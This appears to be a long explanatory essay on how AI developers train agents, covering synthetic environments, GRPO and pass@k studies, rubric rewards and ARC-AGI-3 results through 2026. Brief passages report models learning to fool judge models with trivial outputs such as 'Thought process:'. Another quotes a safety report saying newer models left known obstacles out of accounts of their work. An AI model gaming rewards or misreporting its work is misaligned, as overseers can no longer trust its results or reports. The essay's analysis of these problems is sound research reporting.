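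Kimi K2 also scored well on Tau2-Bench, with 66.1%. Kimi's own summary of the training describes hundreds of subject areas with thousands of real and invented tools, simulated users and a model that judges each trajectory against a list of criteria. *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models* (2025) reports more than 20,000 invented tools. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 60 on the same test from training on simulated data alone, without dedicated reinforcement learning, which gives a clearer idea of what simulated conversations can do.

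A shortage of tasks no longer seems to be the obstacle. *SynthTools* (2025) provides 79,925 checkable tasks with 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, all produced by language models. Wu and colleagues got 109 tasks from more than 11,000 real sessions. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks and reports results close to or better than those of commercial agents on eight tests. The tests measure research ability more directly than reasoning, but they cover work that people do with agents.

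### Replacing the environment with a model

An artificial environment still needs working software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, describe DreamGym, which replaces that software with a second model. When the agent clicks a button, this model generates reasoning about what would happen, then a description of the next page. It also assigns the reward at the end and generates harder versions of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

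The table gives success rates for one Llama model with eight billion parameters. WebShop tests online shopping, ALFWorld tests household tasks in simulated rooms, and WebArena tests tasks on realistic websites. A "real step" is a single action in the original environment.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded sessions | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
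| Reinforcement learning in the original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Training in DreamGym alone came close to training with 80,000 real steps, and adding 5,000 real steps to DreamGym did better than either. The combination's advantage was less consistent under another reinforcement-learning method, where the same Llama model reached 63.9% on WebShop with the combination and 64.2% with real steps alone. Success rates on WebArena stayed low throughout, with none above 14.5% in the paper's table of results, although its text gives rates above 30%.

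When the method did not include inventing new tasks, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. What the agents learned transferred in both directions between shopping and the other websites, and they did better than models fine-tuned directly on the target tasks. It did not transfer well from websites to household tasks.

The zero in the table is misleading, because Chen and colleagues first had to train the simulator on recordings of agents in the original environments. After training on only 10,000 recorded steps, or about a thousand short sessions, the simulator was good enough to train an agent that succeeded on more than half of the WebShop tasks.

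Developers could therefore also use the tool results in usage logs to train a simulator, where later agents could practise as often as needed. By the earlier estimate, tool results make up most of the text in a log, but they add little when an agent is trained only to imitate the session. A simulator seems to need only thousands of recorded steps for each kind of environment, so records of many different systems would be more useful than millions of sessions with the same few.

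### What people still supply

Even data that its makers call synthetic usually begins with something a person made. DeepSeek built its software-repair tasks from millions of reported bugs and their fixes. It kept a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other test. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes creating more tasks by inserting new bugs into a project's working code and writing matching bug reports. People wrote the original code, which serves as the answer to these tasks.

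Other developers start from other human sources. The tasks in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) draw on public tools, office files and software projects. Part of the *K2-Horizon* data starts from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. *Micius-Flash* (2026) used real work scenarios for the semiconductor industry, which experts reviewed before models expanded them into environments. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* derived tool-use trajectories from ordinary written text. The models that expand such material also learned mostly from human writing.

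Synthetic data can be produced without a large archive of usage logs, which weakens the claim that developers need one. A few thousand good starting problems may be enough if a model can vary them and they include the kinds of problems that models fail on. People who design tasks can only include the difficulties they think of, and a model asked for variations tends to produce common ones. Users bring problems that nobody planned for, such as a membership list with missing birth dates. The next step is for models to learn to set useful problems for themselves, which might reduce this dependence on users.

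Real systems are also messier than simulated ones. *SynthTools* leaves out any tool that a model can't imitate reliably. *K2-Horizon* replaces live tools with simulated ones because live servers limit requests and are unstable. Both choices are sensible for running millions of attempts, but they remove some of the failures an agent has to handle in real use. Li and colleagues found that simulated records of programmers were similarly tidy, and that they were useless for training when used alone.

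*KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to restore some of the disorder that synthetic data lacks. The team trained KAT-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, on about 20 billion tokens of programming data from GitHub, simulated trajectories and more than a million fine-tuning examples. They then ran early versions inside commercial coding tools, including Claude Code. The resulting trajectories involved dozens of tools, many mistaken calls, and breaks where the software had shortened the agent's history or changed its mode.

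Imitating these trajectories directly made training unstable, so Zhan and colleagues excluded mistaken tool calls from the training loss but left them in the context, and split the trajectories at the breaks. They do not compare models trained with and without this data, so it is unclear how much the added realism helped. Their method also shows a developer can get untidy trajectories by running its own agents in real software, without waiting for customers.

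Consequences are harder to reproduce. A checking program can detect that an agent deleted a file, but not that someone needed the file a month later. Logs contain this information only if the user comes back to complain, and many don't. Simulation does have an advantage for irreversible mistakes, because an agent can repeatedly delete a file and learn from the mistake without destroying real data. But someone first has to know that the deletion is a mistake, and for less obvious mistakes they may have to learn that from users.

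*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek collects some of its training data from its own employees, who submit cases in which a model failed. A pipeline reconstructs the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions of each failure so that later models can practise on the same task. Other agents attempt the task, and an inspecting agent looks for errors and ways to cheat.

An AI company could do the same with its customers' complaints, if the customers allowed it. The logs would then provide starting points instead of text to imitate. Wu and colleagues had to discard many real sessions because of live services, which simulated tools could replace. This approach would also need far fewer sessions than training on the logs directly, so a company with a modest number of varied users might gain nearly as much as one with millions.

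## Reinforcement learning as a substitute for human examples

In training with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies a problem and an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of tests, and the model produces the solutions itself. If a model can discover new ways of reasoning through this training, it has much less need for records of people and agents at work. But if the training only makes it more consistent at what it could already do, new methods have to come from elsewhere, possibly from usage logs.

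### One group of eight attempts

Suppose a developer turns the membership-list session into a training problem. The check runs the export and passes an attempt only if every member appears and a missing birth date leaves an empty cell. One round of GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group's average, then goes like this:

1. The model attempts the repair eight times. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
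2. The check gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to each that fails. Here two pass and six leave members out.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.
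4. The program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the two successes become more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable.
5. The model moves on to other problems. When this one comes up again, it makes eight new attempts, so the data stays on-policy.

The push on each attempt depends on how many of the eight pass.

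| Attempts that pass | Push on each success | Push on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, but if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. The check also covers only the result, so training reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, including those in any bad steps.

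### Learning without human solutions

The main precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and it beat the strongest existing programs. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, and the rules determined who won each game.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why language models may not repeat this success. A Go board offers at most 361 moves, so there are fewer than 10²⁶ possible sequences of ten moves, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. A language model without pre-training would almost never write a correct solution, so developers start with a pre-trained one. But pre-training also determines what the model tries. An attempt that differs greatly from its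 usual output will probably be nonsense and earn no reward, so training tends to keep the model close to what it already does.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions became longer and included more checking. People had still written the problems and most of the text used in pre-training. Yue and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that this checking behavior comes from the pre-trained models, in which case reinforcement learning only made it more common.

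A model can also set the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues have one model write short programming puzzles and solve them, and check its answers by running the code. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is one minus its success rate, so two successes in eight attempts give 0.75. This favours puzzles that the model solves only occasionally. The trained model did better on average in mathematics and coding than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems.

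In self-play SWE-RL (2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta applied a similar idea to whole software projects. One model learns both to insert bugs into working software and to repair them, and a repair succeeds if it passes the tests. The model trained without bug reports from users, yet it got better at fixing bugs that people had reported. The method still needs software that someone has already written. Both projects also check answers by running code, and a comparable check is much harder to arrange for a legal opinion or a business plan.

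### Base models that catch up

None of this shows whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. A model's single-attempt score can rise because it solves new problems or because it solves old ones more consistently. Yue and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves the problem with probability *p* on each attempt, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

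Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The table shows results for one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics that it had not trained on.

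| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in many attempts. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had not and failed on four that the base model had solved.

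Lucky guesses are a problem for this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could guess, then read its solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model had found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Readers can still miss errors, though. One solution they print as correct contains two addition errors, giving 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer only because the errors cancel. The coding results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

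A model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. In this comparison, examples from a stronger model added abilities that reinforcement learning had not.

### Why the studies disagree

ProRL (2025), a project at NVIDIA, reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles, with measures to keep the model's attempts varied. The project reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve no matter how many attempts it made.

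The kind of problem explains part of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics and code, which are common in pre-training data, while ProRL's clearest gains came on unusual puzzles. The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem.

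Several of ProRL's developers later helped to retest it with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that on one difficult graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded in 96% of first attempts and the base model in 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Of the 3,404 questions in the retest, the later version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model had not, only nine of them in mathematics, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved.

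So both sides had found a real effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why the gains and losses occur together. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's success rate is probably about 1/8, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) would be almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it makes the model favour one way of solving problems over others. Most ordinary training is on problems like this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

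Chen and colleagues also tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they used a variant that makes failed attempts less likely even when there is no success to compare them with. This raised pass@256 above the base model's score on difficult tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more problems out of thirty, while standard GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. Pass@1, however, was somewhat lower than with GRPO on most of the tests. They used only one set of training problems and models with about seven billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

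*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report which problems a model has stopped solving, as well as its final score. This matters for agents that can make several attempts and test each one, because they can use a solution that the model finds only occasionally.

Making old skills more reliable can also let a model solve new problems. Errors compound over a long solution, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out, so raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 8% to 61%. The model can then usually finish a task that it used to fail, without having learned any new kind of step. This would help an agent that loses direction in long tasks, but it would help less with a problem that needs an idea the model never tries.

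### When a model can combine what it knows

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests whether models that know every step can combine them. The experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Qu fine-tuned three small models on each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then asked for sequences of two to four operations. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each.

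Reinforcement learning did not improve two of these models. The third went from 0% to 47.6% on single attempts. Qu checked the training records and found that this model had succeeded on six of 2,000 problems during practice. Those few successes were evidently enough to start the learning, so the model did not learn the skill from nothing.

A few worked examples also helped the other models begin learning. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning for models that knew both operations.

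| Worked combinations added | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the result suggests that a few hundred complete human solutions may be enough to get a model from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. After that, it can improve through its own practice.

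*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts only if pre-training had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Whether reinforcement learning works at all can also depend on earlier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker project, in which one reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose earlier training contained less material rich in reasoning.

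Some researchers still think that reinforcement learning mainly changes what a model writes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that it improves a model's answers without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls its success "highly contingent" on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Most of the newer evidence fits the survey's description. Practice can take a model beyond its starting point, but it works best on problems the model already solves occasionally.

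### What more practice costs

A model can learn to solve harder problems by making more attempts at each. Training with ProRL stopped improving the model after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and the model began to improve again. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. This requires 32 times as many attempts per problem, although the hardware generated them nearly twice as fast in the larger batches.

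*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, examines the returns more systematically, with experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as computing power increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₁ / C)^B)

R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power used so far, C₁ is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1. It reaches 40% at C₁, 56.4% with ten times as much computing power and 59.6% with a hundred times as much, so the second tenfold increase adds about three percentage points.

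Some changes to the reinforcement learning method raise the success rate at which a model levels off, while others only help it reach that level sooner. Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a long training run from its early part, so a developer can abandon a poor method before paying for the full run. Their predictions are for problems like those in training, so they don't show how well a model will do on unfamiliar ones.

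Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from longer thinking. In one comparison, training let a model make good use of reasoning traces about 30 times as long as before. Its answers also improved when the length of the traces was held fixed, but by much less. Longer traces cost money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

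Ord then compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. The model's AIME score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimates that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing power. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so he had to estimate these amounts from the charts. The results may also differ on other tests.

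This was affordable at first because developers had spent so little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pre-training, spending ten times as much on it raises the total cost of training by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the cheap gains would soon end. That conclusion depends on the methods staying about as inefficient as they were, but both BroRL and the work on scaling curves suggest that developers can improve them.

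The usual reply is that developers can cut the false starts from long solutions and train the next model on what remains, so that it solves similar problems with less thinking. Experiments in which models learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions show that one model can learn to reason from another's output, but not how many times developers can repeat the cycle before the models stop improving. Cutting too much could also remove the checks, which are among the most useful parts of a long solution.

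### Work that no program can check

Many tasks have no known answer and no test. Developers often score these with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the risk of an allergic reaction". A judging model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues found that this worked better for medical questions than having a judging model give each answer one overall score. But someone has to choose the criteria, and an answer can meet all of them and still be bad advice.

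A judging model can also be easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some judges accepted answers that were only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". A model in training will learn such tricks if they earn a reward. Developers can train a judge to resist the tricks they know about, but a test with a definite result is still harder to fool.

Developers could avoid the problem if practice in mathematics and code improved reasoning in every domain. The evidence is mixed. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on worked solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other kinds of task, while fine-tuning often made the model worse at them. But the DeepSeek model that had practised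 only search and code did not improve on tests with other tools.

Part of an apparent gain may also come from learning to format answers, which is useful but won't help a model with reasoning tasks such as diagnosing a patient. Chen and colleagues found that their base model scored higher on every mathematics test when they accepted a correct answer anywhere in the marked parts of its response. They think short training improves scores partly because the model learns to present answers in the form the check expects.

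### What users could supply

Reinforcement learning makes worked examples of routine tasks much less valuable, because a model can produce its own. The model still needs problems of the right difficulty, and users bring many that nobody would have thought to invent. A developer could have the current model attempt each request eight times and keep the requests it solves at least once but not every time. This requires a copy of the user's project and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded. *SWE-Together* managed to provide both for fewer than one session in a hundred.

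Requests on which the model always fails could still be useful if a user guided the agent to a solution step by step, because the log then contains a complete example that the model could not have produced alone. Qu's experiment suggests that a few hundred of these examples might be enough to make practice possible. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions did not reduce the total number of problems a model could solve on any of six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning on the same problems reduced it on four. A developer could first train the model on the examples to widen what it can do, then use practice to make it reliable.

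Users' reactions matter most where no check exists. Cursor already turns them into rewards, but a user normally reacts to one attempt, and the method in the first table needs several attempts. A developer can solve this by turning the reaction into a check. For example, the complaint at line 9 of the membership-list session can become a test that every member appears in the export, and the model can practise against that test as often as necessary. For work such as legal advice, the complaint could become one line of a rubric. Each correction would be far more useful than a single example, but only for faults that users notice and report.

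## Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

If any of these kinds of training is closing the reasoning gap, newer models should do better on problems that nobody prepared them for. Such problems are hard to identify because developers don't publish their training data. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, is one careful attempt to provide them. In March 2026 the best language model scored 0.50% on it. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%.

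### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games unfamiliar

The ARC Prize Foundation has published three versions of its test. In the first two, the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. In the third, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to learn them by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

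*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, describes how the designers tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered a new game too similar to an earlier one if a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, two games would be too similar if one 200-line program could replace two 200-line solutions.

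ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less with them. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for its own competition.

ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and could keep it if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

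The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, in *h* actions, gets 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%. A score of about 30% could therefore come from a model that finishes every level with 1.8 times as many actions as a person, or from one that plays well but gets stuck early in most games.

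### Scores from March to November 2026

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps any notes the model writes but discards its hidden reasoning after each action. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, also reports a score for this model with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's method of condensing the earlier parts of a long session.

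| Model | Standard conditions | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The left-hand column compares models under the same conditions. The right-hand column is closer to what customers get, since they can use the same features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such features if they were available to everyone and were not developed for this test.

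Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which admits it made the same comparison, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the figures come from different harnesses. Under standard conditions, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, not thirteen. Sol's 38.3% may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

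The newest scores leave almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November. These results resemble Astra's score with context management more than its Standard score, so they shouldn't be treated as a continuation of the left-hand column. Scores on the earlier tests also rose quickly. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025 scored 37.6%, and GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%.

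GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on these games but is still unreliable at some other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that the model interrupts long tasks with odd questions and repeats steps in loops. It scored 53 on an index of coding-agent tests, the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Users in the public logs often complained about false reports, so faults recorded in logs can persist or get worse even when a model does extremely well on unfamiliar puzzles.

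### Whether developers trained for the test

Sceptics can argue that high scores reflect training aimed at the benchmark. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Training on millions of synthetic grid puzzles with automatically checked solutions could cover the possible rules so densely that a model would hardly need to adapt to a new one.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. ARC Prize assigns those colours to those numbers, but the model's instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had evidently learned from ARC material, though this doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

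Specialised systems can solve some ARC puzzles by preparing for that one format, without anything like the general ability of a large language model. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), Cognizant says it trained a model with only 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data, and that training and testing together took a little over four hours on one processor. The model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a program with no neural network.

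Preparation for the earlier tests does not seem to carry over to ARC-AGI-3. Several smaller models on the *Results* page do well on the grid puzzles in the earlier tests but very badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
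| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

A developer could still have prepared a large model for ARC-AGI-3 by training it on thousands of imitations of the 25 public games, which have been available since March. ARC Prize aims to rank only models without such preparation, but it cannot inspect their training data.

An experiment with harnesses, software that helps models play, suggests that narrow preparation would fail on some games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other public games. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Astra scored 99.9%, so it can't have failed any game completely, since one such failure among 55 games would have lowered its score by 1.8 percentage points. If templates explain the result, they must have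 covered every hidden game, either because the games leaked or because the imitations were extremely varied.

Astra's methods also don't look like simple retrieval. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record positions, rules and planned sequences of actions. In a separate test where it could also run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. By contrast, in Sotala's sliding puzzle, Claude had known a suitable method but did not use it until he asked for one. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that games are useful evidence because the agent has to act, observe the consequences and reason from them, while the older tests mainly check the final grid.

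### How much practice a model needs

ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to the complaint that models need too much practice. ARC Prize tested about 500 people on the benchmark before releasing it. With the provider's context management and Astra's highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human median includes only people who finished the level, so players who gave up do not skew the comparison in Astra's favor.

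The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the release, ARC Prize had expected instead that a model might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person.

An action count doesn't measure how much a model thinks between actions. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

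The count also covers only practice within a game. It leaves out a person's years of earlier experience, perhaps including video games, and a model's training on more text than anyone could read and an unknown number of practice tasks. Sutskever's example of two programming students was about the total practice needed to become good at something. Astra shows that a trained model can learn a small game with fixed rules from very little experience, but not that training such a model has become efficient.

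*EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed group at the Chinese company ByteDance, measures learning on longer and more realistic work. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can run its own tests any number of times and submit its work to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task.

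Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far followed the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with hours of work in place of computing power and a starting score of zero:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Suppose an agent has a ceiling (S_max) of 60 points, takes two hours to reach half of it (t_mid), which is 30 points, and has a steepness (β) of 1. It has 45 points after six hours and 51 after twelve. Another twelve hours would add four more. By fitting the curve to the average scores from the first six and a half hours, the researchers could predict the rest with a typical error of less than one point. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

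An agent can raise its best score by guessing repeatedly, without learning anything. To test for this, *EdgeBench* compared continuous work with independent restarts, and agents did better when they could build on their earlier experience. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months.

This is probably the most direct evidence that models are getting better at learning within a single job. Nineteen of the tasks imitate professional work, and many of these include several rounds of comments like those a client would make. But Patel's biologist would also want an assistant to remember next week what it learned today, and improvement within one run doesn't show that a model can do that.

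The comparison with people is limited. Experts needed an estimated 57.2 hours per task on average, and up to 320. The tasks are therefore substantial, but these estimates do not show how quickly a person's results improve with each hour of work. An agent may also try far more things in an hour than a person can, so rapid improvement over time does not imply that it learns more from each attempt.

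### Open research problems

Success at advanced mathematics doesn't appear to guarantee success at simple but unfamiliar games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Nobody had solved it before, so the model cannot have memorised the solution. Yet the same model scored 7.8% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on such games.

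Such announcements omit how many other problems a model failed to solve. Testing models on a fixed set of problems shows their failures too. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave models a fixed budget for the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set, and they solved two.

Mathematicians had not solved the open problems either, so the low score on them does not show that models do worse than people. Some of these problems may be solvable by a known method that nobody had thought to apply, so they may not all test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A model trained on most of the literature has an advantage in finding such a method. In November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, but he had not yet examined the claim.

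Research outside mathematics also requires judgement about what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents in two cases on questions from unpublished AI research. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the model is older than Astra. Still, the result fits Forethought's concern about the shortage of data on research taste.

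### The sceptics' forecasts

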